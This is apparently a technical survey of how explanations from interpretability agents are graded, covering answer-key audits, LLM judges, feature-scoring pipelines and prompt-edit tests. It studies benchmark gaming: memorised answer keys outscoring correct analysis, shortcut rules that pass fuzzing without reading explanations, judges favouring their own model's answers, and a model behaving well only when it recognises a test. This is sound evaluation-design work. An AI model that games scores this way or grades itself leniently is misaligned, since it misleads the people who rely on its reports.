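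The label could still be right. The key describes what the head does on IOI sentences, where it copies information about the first "John" to the next token. A head could do this reliably and still behave differently on other text. An evaluator could settle the question by measuring the head's attention on IOI sentences, at the token after the first "John". The agent's experiments started from IOI prompts, so its failure to find a consistent pattern is arguably better evidence against the label than the 42%.

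The case against some of the "value fetcher" heads in the Entity Tracking key is stronger, because Haklay and colleagues tested them on the task itself, using three checks on 500 examples. The table shows one head that passes and one that doesn't.

| Check | Value fetcher should do this | Head 18.3 | Head 24.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends most to the correct object | Usually | 89% | 17% |
| Logit lens ranks a wrong object from the prompt first | Rarely | 2% | 66% |
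| Patching the head raises the correct object's probability by at least 1% | Rarely | 4% | 18% |

Head 24.5 isn't an isolated case, since only 12 of the 40 heads in the group attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. The patching results are weaker evidence against the label, because the highest figure for any head was 18%. The label might still fairly describe what the 40 heads achieve together, but the agent has to explain them one at a time.

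An agent that recites the paper scores higher on a flawed key than one that analyses the model correctly. The Entity Tracking key has 64 labels for its 61 heads, because two heads appear in more than one group. Suppose 10 of those labels are wrong and each label counts equally. An agent that has memorised the key scores 1.00, while one that explains every head correctly scores 54/64, or 0.84.

The evaluator can audit a key by running checks like these on the task's own prompts, at the token position where the component is supposed to act. Ideally, the evaluator should set the pass marks in advance and finish the audit before any agent takes the test. Rechecking only the labels that an agent disputes would bias the result, because it would find errors that lowered the agent's score but miss those that raised it. If a label fails, the evaluator can reword it, accept a second answer or drop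 the component.

Answer keys for trained circuits come from programs, so wrong labels should be rarer, but the keys can leave out details that the judge needs. HyVE lost a point for saying that head 1.2 in the frac_prevs circuit favours "x" tokens, but Khan and colleagues wrote in the reference note only that the head attends "over previous positions". If a mark depends on the attention pattern, the note should describe that pattern.

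### Forced matching and open grading

Haklay and colleagues used forced matching, in which the judge has to pick the published description that best fits an explanation. In open grading, the judge compares the explanation with the right description and decides how much of that description the agent recovered.

Forced matching handles differences in wording well, and a strict judge and a lenient one may well make the same choice. But the judge can't answer "none of these", so a vague explanation gets full credit if the right description is the closest match.

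An agent might write that head 9.9, a name mover, "helps the model work out who should receive the gift." Of the six descriptions in the key, the judge would almost certainly pick the one for name movers, which is about identifying and outputting the recipient. But the agent's sentence is just as true of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name.

A rubric that covers what the head reads, where it reads from, and what it writes exposes the problem. The last column of this table uses the summary that Haklay and colleagues' agent wrote for the same head.

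| Rubric item | Answer key | Vague sentence | Agent's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | The recipient's name | Not stated | The name of the person who isn't acting |
| From where? | That name's earlier mention, when the model is at the final "to" | Not stated | The people mentioned earlier, when the model is at "to" |
| What does it write? | A signal that makes that name more likely | Not stated | A signal that promotes that name |
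| Rubric score | | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Forced match | | Correct | Correct |

The rubric should contain only claims that have passed the audit and that the agent could have tested. People wrote the published descriptions for other purposes, so an evaluator can't turn every claim in them into a rubric item. The description of negative name movers includes a hypothesis that these heads guard against overconfident errors, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for leaving out a guess. According to the name-mover description, the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention. An agent may have no way to discover this if it studies one head at a time with tools that don't trace connections between heads.

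Some descriptions are also too similar for forced matching. The Pythia key has two kinds of copy-suppression head, and their descriptions begin with the same two sentences. They differ in whether the head suppresses the recipient's name, which hurts performance, or the subject's name, which helps. If an agent correctly reports that a head reduces confidence in names it attends to, but doesn't say which name, the judge has to guess between the two descriptions. A rubric can give credit for the part the agent got right.

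Open grading can also show what went wrong. In a project on explaining sparse autoencoder features, Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted explanations that cover most of a feature's activations, stay brief, hold up against attempts to disprove them, have clear boundaries and state any effect on the output. They checked 50 explanations from Delphi, a widely used one-shot tool, and found that 19 failed. Seven were not sensitive enough, seven missed that the feature seemed to be mainly about the model's output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. These were the researchers' own judgements, but they are more useful to a developer than a 62% pass rate alone.

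### Tags, notes and two judges

AgenticInterpBench combines a fixed list of role tags with open grading. The agent's tag for each component has to match the key exactly, so this part needs no judge. HyVE doesn't see the list until it has finished its experiments, so it can't use the list to come up with hypotheses to test.

The agent also writes a note on what the component does in this task, and the judges score it from 0 to 2:

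- **2:** The note gives the component's role correctly. HyVE's note that the MLP in frac_prevs detects whether each token is "x" earned this score.
- **1:** The note captures the main role but is vague, incomplete or wrong about part of the mechanism. HyVE's note on head 1.2 is an example.
- **0:** The note describes a different function. In another circuit, a head counts how many times each token has appeared so far. The agent wrote that it mainly preserves local information at "c" tokens.

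Khan and colleagues then rescale the notes' scores to run from 0 to 1. The judges mark the agent's description of the overall task as right or wrong.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score every answer separately, and the benchmark keeps the lower score. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider it worse to give too much credit to a false claim about a mechanism than too little to an incomplete one. The rule also prevents either judge from raising a model's score alone.

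To see what the rule does, suppose each judge wrongly gives full marks to 10% of flawed notes and wrongly marks down 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, both judges will give a flawed note full marks only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), but at least one will mark down a correct note 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so in practice both rates would be closer to 10%.

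The published scores show how much the rule costs each model. The third row is the average of the first two.

| Score for notes | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two judges | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Lower score for each note | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

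For any two scores $a$ and $b$,

$$\min(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2},$$

so the rule takes away half of the average disagreement between the judges. GPT-5.4 loses 0.07, which means that the judges differed by 0.14 on average. One step on the rescaled scale is 0.5, so they must have disagreed on about 28% of GPT-5.4's notes, assuming that they never differed by two steps. The same calculation gives only about 10% for Qwen, whose notes both judges often considered wrong.

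The lower score therefore depends partly on how often the judges disagree, and adding a third judge could lower it but not raise it. It isn't comparable with an average, or with the lowest score from a larger panel. Gemini's lead over Claude, 0.59 to 0.58, means little because the two judges ranked these models in opposite orders.

### Agreement with people

Khan and colleagues checked the judges against two computer-science graduate students. The students rated answers from all four models on 10 tasks with 17 components, which gave 68 notes and 40 task descriptions. They didn't know which model had written which answer. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two human scores, as they did for the judges, and measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

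$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each side awards each score.

Suppose the humans and the judges each pass 22 of the 40 task descriptions and agree on 36. Then $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505, so κ is (0.90 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), about 0.80. If each side had passed 36 of the 40, the same four disagreements would give a κ of only 0.44, because two sides that pass nearly everything often agree by chance. An evaluator should therefore publish the full table of scores along with κ.

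For the notes, Khan and colleagues used a weighted version that counts a disagreement between 1 and 2 as half as serious as one between 0 and 2.

| Sample | Comparison | Notes | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models: 68 notes, 40 tasks | One person with the other | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| | Lower human score with lower judge score | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude only: 110 notes, 62 tasks | One person with the other | 0.80 | 0.96 |
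| | Lower human score with lower judge score | 0.75 | 0.86 |

On the notes, the judges agreed with the people nearly as well as the people agreed with each other, and on the tasks somewhat less well. These results are for the combined scores. When Khan and colleagues compared single judges with single people on the smaller sample, κ for the notes ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, so an evaluator who uses only one judge can't assume the combined scores' κ of 0.76.

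The samples are also small. In the worked example with 40 descriptions, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the descriptions cover only 10 tasks. Since the people and the judges all worked from the same key, their agreement is not evidence that the key is right.

### Judges that favour their own model

A judge may be too generous to answers that its own model wrote. This matters little with forced matching, because favouring an explanation doesn't tell the judge which description to pick. Haklay and colleagues also used a GPT judge for a Claude agent. The risk is greater with open grading, particularly on AgenticInterpBench, where both judge models are also tested as agents.

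Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise yes-or-no criteria prevent this bias. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test, and counted how often each judge passed answers that had failed a criterion. On the coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The evidence was weaker on the instruction-following benchmark, where only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias.

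On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias on the instruction-following benchmark but didn't remove it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such bias when judges didn't know who had produced an answer. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and each other's choices from 1 to 7. The elements were ready-made sentences, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style. Seven of the ten judges gave their own choices a higher average, but some models chose better than others. The average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

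They then told the judges that a selection was either "your own" or from another language model, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

The two results are compatible. A model that writes faulty code may fail to see the fault when it judges that code, which would look like favouritism even if the judge did not know who wrote it. This kind of shared mistake cannot arise when the task is choosing story elements. Roytburg and colleagues (2026), whom Chae and colleagues cite, attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers. That suggests a good answer key should help, because comparing a note with a reference is easier than working out whether code runs.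 *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compared judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, also reports less bias in larger models.

Khan and colleagues found no consistent sign of self-preference in their own scores. On the notes, GPT-5.4 was the harsher judge of its own work. On the task descriptions, though, each judge was kinder to its own model:

| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4's answers | Claude's answers | Gemini's answers |
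|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The gaps amount to four or five of the 84 tasks and don't change the ranking. They could be due to chance, but mild self-preference would produce the same pattern. Readers couldn't have seen this pattern if Khan and colleagues had published only the combined score.

### Writing the rubric and choosing the judges

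Before the judge reads an explanation, the evaluator should remove anything that identifies the agent or its underlying model, as well as component numbers that might prompt the judge to recall a paper. The experiment with labels suggests that even the phrase "another language model" can affect a score. Hiding names doesn't help when the judge and the agent make the same mistakes, so at least one judge should come from a model family that isn't being tested.

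The agent should have to make claims that could turn out to be false. A form with separate fields for what the component reads, where it reads from, and what it writes makes it harder for the agent to rely on vague phrases such as "helps" or "plays a role in". Anything outside the fields scores zero. In its full explanation of head 9.9, the agent remarks that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment on the head could contradict.

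Wrong details should cost marks. On the 0-to-2 scale, a note that is vague and a note with a false detail can both score 1, so an unsure agent may as well add the detail. Suppose instead that each correct claim earns one mark, each false claim loses $c$ marks, and a blank scores zero. An agent that is right with probability $p$ gains on average by making the claim only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

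With a penalty of one mark for a wrong answer, guessing raises the agent's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a three-mark penalty raises that threshold to 75%. A heavy penalty would also discourage the agent from reporting honest but uncertain findings, so one mark is probably a sensible start.

The judge should count a claim as false only if the key contradicts it. For example, the agent reported that head 9.9 doesn't respond to companies, and the key doesn't mention this. The judge should leave such a claim unscored until someone has tested it, or the agent will lose marks for finding something new.

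Penalties need extra care if the judge and the agent use the same model. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that deduct marks than on those that award them. The evaluator could have a judge from another model family decide which claims are false, and ask a person to check a sample.

The published results should give each judge's scores separately for each agent, along with the combined score and the rule for combining them. Readers can then check for a pattern like the one in the task descriptions. The evaluator should also finalise the rubric before developers start tuning agents to it. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised their agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because their automatic scorer gave that style higher scores.

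## Scoring an explanation against the target model's behaviour

An evaluator can score an explanation without a written answer key if the explanation predicts something about the target model. The evaluator runs the model and checks the prediction, as *Pando* does with the model's decisions on new cases. Errors in a published key then don't affect the score. An agent that accurately describes head 24.5 in the Entity Tracking circuit would get credit, even though the head doesn't behave like the "value fetcher" in the key. But predictions can be accurate even when the scorer doesn't use the explanation or the explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

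### Predicting where a feature fires

Researchers developed most of these scores for single neurons and sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns in a model's activations. An explanation of a feature describes the text that activates it, so a reader should be able to use the explanation to predict where the feature fires in new text.

In simulation scoring, which OpenAI introduced in its 2023 work on neurons, a language model reads the explanation and predicts the activation on every token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, with the tokens from all the texts pooled together. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, and bars mark averages, then

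$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

The choice of test texts affects which mistakes lower an explanation's score most. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. Suppose the texts have 100 tokens and the feature fires equally strongly on four of them, two after each contraction. If "stop" appears only once elsewhere, the broad explanation scores 0.89 and the narrow one 0.70. If it appears four times elsewhere, both score about 0.70. Many test texts come from places where the feature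 fires, so the first case is probably more typical. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, meaning that the score depends more on covering the activating text than on excluding the rest.

Detection and fuzzing replace the numbers with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides which of several texts contain the feature. In fuzzing, the evaluator marks some tokens in each text, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prints typical prompts, which assign the model the role of a "meticulous linguistics researcher" and have it return a list of ones and zeros. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) treats fuzzing as stricter, because the model has to judge particular tokens instead of a whole text.

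A common score for both is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big(\text{share of activating examples answered yes} + \text{share of other examples answered no}\big).$$

Suppose a test has 20 activating examples and 5 non-activating ones. A scorer that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 0.80 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as random guessing.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced fuzzing and detection, also tested random explanations. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with real explanations and 0.51 with random ones, so the scorer was using the explanations. This doesn't show that the test data were sound, because a language model given the wrong explanation will tend to answer "no" throughout, even if something else in the data reveals the right answers.

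### Passing without reading the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Chen looked for giveaways in how the evaluator built each example. The paper tests explanation-free rules, which answer from the way each example was built, without using the explanation or the text.

The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating examples and five others, usually 17 tokens long. The examples below are invented but have the same structure. They use the "stop" feature and treat every word and comma as one token.

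| | Text, with marks | Positions with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Activating | My coach kept shouting at us , don't «stop» running until you reach the old wooden gate | 9 |
| Not activating | The museum «opens» at ten «on» weekdays and closes early in «winter» when the «days» are short | 3, 6, 12, 15 |

Neuronpedia cuts each activating example around the token where the feature fires most strongly, so in 91.3% of them this peak is the ninth token, the middle one. It then marks the tokens with strong activations, which nearly always include the peak. A non-activating example has no peak, so the program uses a random number generator to pick which positions to mark. But it restarts the generator for each example, so it marks the same positions in every non-activating example in the run. It also marks more tokens in these examples, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the activating ones.

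A rule can therefore answer "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, and get both examples in the table right.

| Scorer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the ninth token marked? | 0.979 |
| Does the number of marks differ from the number on non-activating examples? | 0.969 |
| Language models that read the explanation | 0.838 |

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code, and had to infer which version Neuronpedia used. If the program had instead placed the marks on non-activating examples uniformly at random, the ninth token would have been marked in about one in five of them (3.6/17), and the centre rule's expected score would have been 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would have beaten the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, or about half. The result for the counting rule is more certain because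 that rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

The same cropping affects simulation. Take a rule that predicts an activation of 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else. If the feature fires only on centre tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are at the centre (1/17) and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the activations at the centre divided by their mean. For a feature that fires equally strongly in 20 windows and not at all in the other five, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4. That makes $\kappa$ 0.5 and the correlation 0.89. Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens and with varying strength, but the rule still averaged 0.732 over the 500 features. On a separate set of 49 features, an open Llama model that read the explanations scored 0.386, compared with 0.720 for the rule.

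Longer windows don't solve the problem. Neuronpedia's newer runs on a Gemma model use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere. The centre rule scored 0.552 on these, but the counting rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. This comparison covers just 12 features. In the current version of Delphi, every non-activating example has a mark at one fixed position, so a rule that checks that position scored 0.978. Chen also noticed that Delphi had already shown 10 of its 50 activating test examples to the model that wrote the explanation.

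OpenAI's neuron data have a different weakness. The files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none in the others had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it can't have used the same rule. But the result means that a simulator could get a respectable score by recognising which texts activate the neuron, without identifying which tokens matter.

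### What the shortcuts do to published scores

The language models may not have used these shortcuts. In a smaller set of runs, Chen found 16 examples per scorer where the centre rule gave the wrong answer. The language models correctly rejected all five non-activating examples with a mark at the centre, and correctly accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating examples without one. But 16 examples are too few to be conclusive, and the models tended to score higher on features where the counting rule also did well.

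Chen also checked whether cropping changes which features look well explained. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a fixed list of answers. It ranked 49 features in a similar order on Neuronpedia's examples and on new ones without the centre cue (rank correlation 0.73). Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the new examples, but these were also longer and included more text where the feature doesn't fire. Comparing two agents on the same examples may therefore still be sound, but an agent's absolute score is poor evidence that its explanations are good.

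Training a scorer on such data increases the danger. Chen trained a small model to predict where features fire, and it scored 0.526 on held-out features. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on text without the centre cue.

### Removing the cues and reporting what remains

Each cue needs its own remedy. To remove the position cue, the evaluator can cut a window around each activation at a random offset, so that the peak is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. Chen did this with 64-token windows, and even the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, had a correlation of only 0.015 with the activations. The evaluator must also put the model's usual beginning-of-text token before each window. Without it, the first real token produces extreme values, which accounted for a median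 of 84% of the feature's total activation.

To remove the marking cues, the evaluator can copy each non-activating example's set of marked positions from a randomly chosen activating example of the same feature and length. The reason this works is a limit on any rule that looks only at the marks:

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV}).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in the probability of any pattern of marks between the two kinds of example. It is 1 if the two kinds share no patterns, and 0 if each pattern is equally common in both. With copied marks it is 0, so no such rule can average better than 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

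In the next control, the evaluator shuffles the explanations, giving the scorer the explanation of a different feature and keeping everything else the same. On the random-offset windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both were evidently using the explanations. Jev's maker doesn't disclose how Jev works or what it was trained on, and two open models of the same type did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones. Chen presents Jev only as proof that a scorer can pass, and reports no affiliation with the company or funding from it.

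Evaluators should also publish, beside every score, the score that the best explanation-free rule gets on the same examples. This serves as the guessing floor for behavioural scores. The evaluator should list the rules in advance, because the best of many rules tried afterwards will look stronger than it is. A score is evidence about the explanation only if it beats the best rule and falls to that rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores do not beat the best rule, regardless of how the scorers reached their answers.

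For simulation, the evaluator can also separate skill at picking out tokens from skill at picking out texts. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{v\hat v}\;r_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between predicted and real activations after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the predicted and real averages. $v$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between texts, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. Jev's 0.331 consists of 0.285 from within texts and 0.045 from between them, so most of it comes from identifying which tokens matter.

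Scores from different pipelines still aren't comparable. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that settings such as the choice of text collection affect scores more than the design of the network under study does. An evaluator comparing two agents should use the same set of examples for both.

### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

A feature's explanation can predict where the feature fires without describing how the model behaves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a reader can predict what the model would have done if the prompt had been different, a standard called counterfactual simulatability.

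Their system, CHIVE, first has to find behaviours worth explaining. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** It collects 30 responses from the target model to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
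4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weaker investigations.

In one investigation, the agent studied a short function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses had the mistake. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, so the names were causing the mistake. Adding a comment to explain what the inputs really do helped surprisingly little, as the error rate was still 73%.

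Karvonen and colleagues base the answer key on measured results rather than the agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong. Each test question is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims with changes in between. The false claims are hard to spot because each one was a hypothesis that the agent chose to test.

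With 30 responses before and after an edit, the standard error of the change is up to 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but when the measured change is 15 points, the true change could be 30. Repeating the edits helps, and about 90% of the claims held up when the researchers repeated them. They also removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma, the pipeline turned 4,714 prompts into 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

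### Tools that didn't improve the predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with a label for each. A predictor agent received the conversation and a claim, could use one of the tools up to five times, and gave the probability that the claim was true. They compared this with the same agent reading only the conversation.

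The scores below are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more or fewer tool calls, and on all 4,433 unfiltered claims. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

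The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "no effect". Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from another tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

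The outputs described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but very rarely the connection between them. Of 479 true claims, a judge found only three for which the outputs explicitly stated that the edited part caused the behaviour.

This is good evidence against using such readings alone to support causal claims. In their post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues say that such claims should be treated as only suggestive, although Anthropic, where most of them work, regularly uses similar tools in its safety reports. The result is much weaker evidence about interpretability agents that run experiments, because the predictors could read activations but not patch them. The researchers disallowed patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to measuring the answer directly.

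The test also favours methods that look only at inputs and outputs, because every answer comes from editing a prompt. A member of the team points this out in a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post. Interpretability may be more useful when nobody can make a suitable edit, for example to learn whether a model avoided causing serious harm only because it recognised a test. The team member still counts the result as evidence against the interpretability tools, because they could plausibly have helped and didn't.

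### Using prompt edits to grade an explanation

An evaluator can grade an agent's explanation by giving it to a predictor and measuring how much its predictions of the target model's behaviour improve. The result depends heavily on the choice of predictor. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations that models had learned to write about their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but hurt the strongest ones, which already did well from the conversation and were misled by confident, specific details that were often wrong. The evaluator should therefore report each predictor's score with and without the explanation.

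The comparison without the explanation also shows how much a capable model can guess. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training ended before the cases came out, and asked for five possible causes. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Opus 4.1 gave this cause as its first guess in nine of ten attempts. Across all four cases and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. So an agent that produced the same explanations after a long investigation might have learned very little from it.

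### Swapping heads that should do the same job

CHIVE's questions concern prompts and responses, so they can't be used to grade an explanation of one attention head. For circuits, Haklay and colleagues propose a score based on how the agent groups the components. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should leave the target model's predictions almost unchanged.

A head has two sets of weights that the evaluator can exchange separately. The query-key weights determine which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value weights determine what it writes. After each exchange, Haklay and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the original ones, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. For original probabilities $P$, new probabilities $Q$ and their average $M$, it is

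$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}.$$

With these logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. If an exchange lowered "Mary" from 0.9 to 0.6 and "John" took the rest both times, it would be about 0.30. The distance between two heads is the average for the two exchanges:

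$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\,(D_{\text{query-key}}+D_{\text{output-value}}).$$

The researchers measured this for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples of the task. A silhouette score then shows whether each head is closer to its own cluster than to the others. For head $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other heads in its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

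$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

which is positive if the head fits its own cluster better. The score for the whole grouping is the average over the heads.

As an example, take two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 8.6, with these invented distances:

| | 9.6 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
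| 8.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |

If the agent groups the heads correctly, head 9.6 has an $a$ of 0.1 and a $b$ of 0.45, the average of 0.4 and 0.5, so its silhouette is (0.45 − 0.1)/0.45, or 0.78. Head 9.9 has the same silhouette, and heads 7.3 and 8.6 have silhouettes of 0.50 and 0.60. The score is 0.66. If the agent instead paired 9.6 with 7.3 and 9.9 with 8.6, the silhouettes would be −0.25, −0.50, −0.25 and −0.30, in the order of the table, and the score about −0.33.

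The real scores were much closer together. The last column is Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently the groupings with higher silhouettes were also closer to the published ones. It is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-shot system, mean | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
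| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

On the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups had silhouette scores well above the agent's, and the agent's groups scored well above random ones. Groupings with higher silhouettes also tended to agree better with the published circuit, but this relationship did not appear in Pythia-160M (p = 0.81). This may be because four of the seven published groups in Pythia each contain only one head. A cluster of one scores 0 by the usual convention, so an agent would gain nothing by reproducing those groups.

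The agent's experiments may also contribute little to its lead over random groups. The clustering step automatically sorts the heads by token position, which could produce much of the gap because the random groups matched the clusters only in size. An evaluator should include a grouping by position and layer as a baseline. Memorisation would also help, since an agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, which is higher than the tested agent's average.

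The distance has a blind spot for heads in the same layer. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the two heads' attention weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$ for their output-value weights, and $X$ for the vectors they read. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, so exchanging either set of weights changes the layer's output by

$$(A_1-A_2)\,X\,(W_2-W_1).$$

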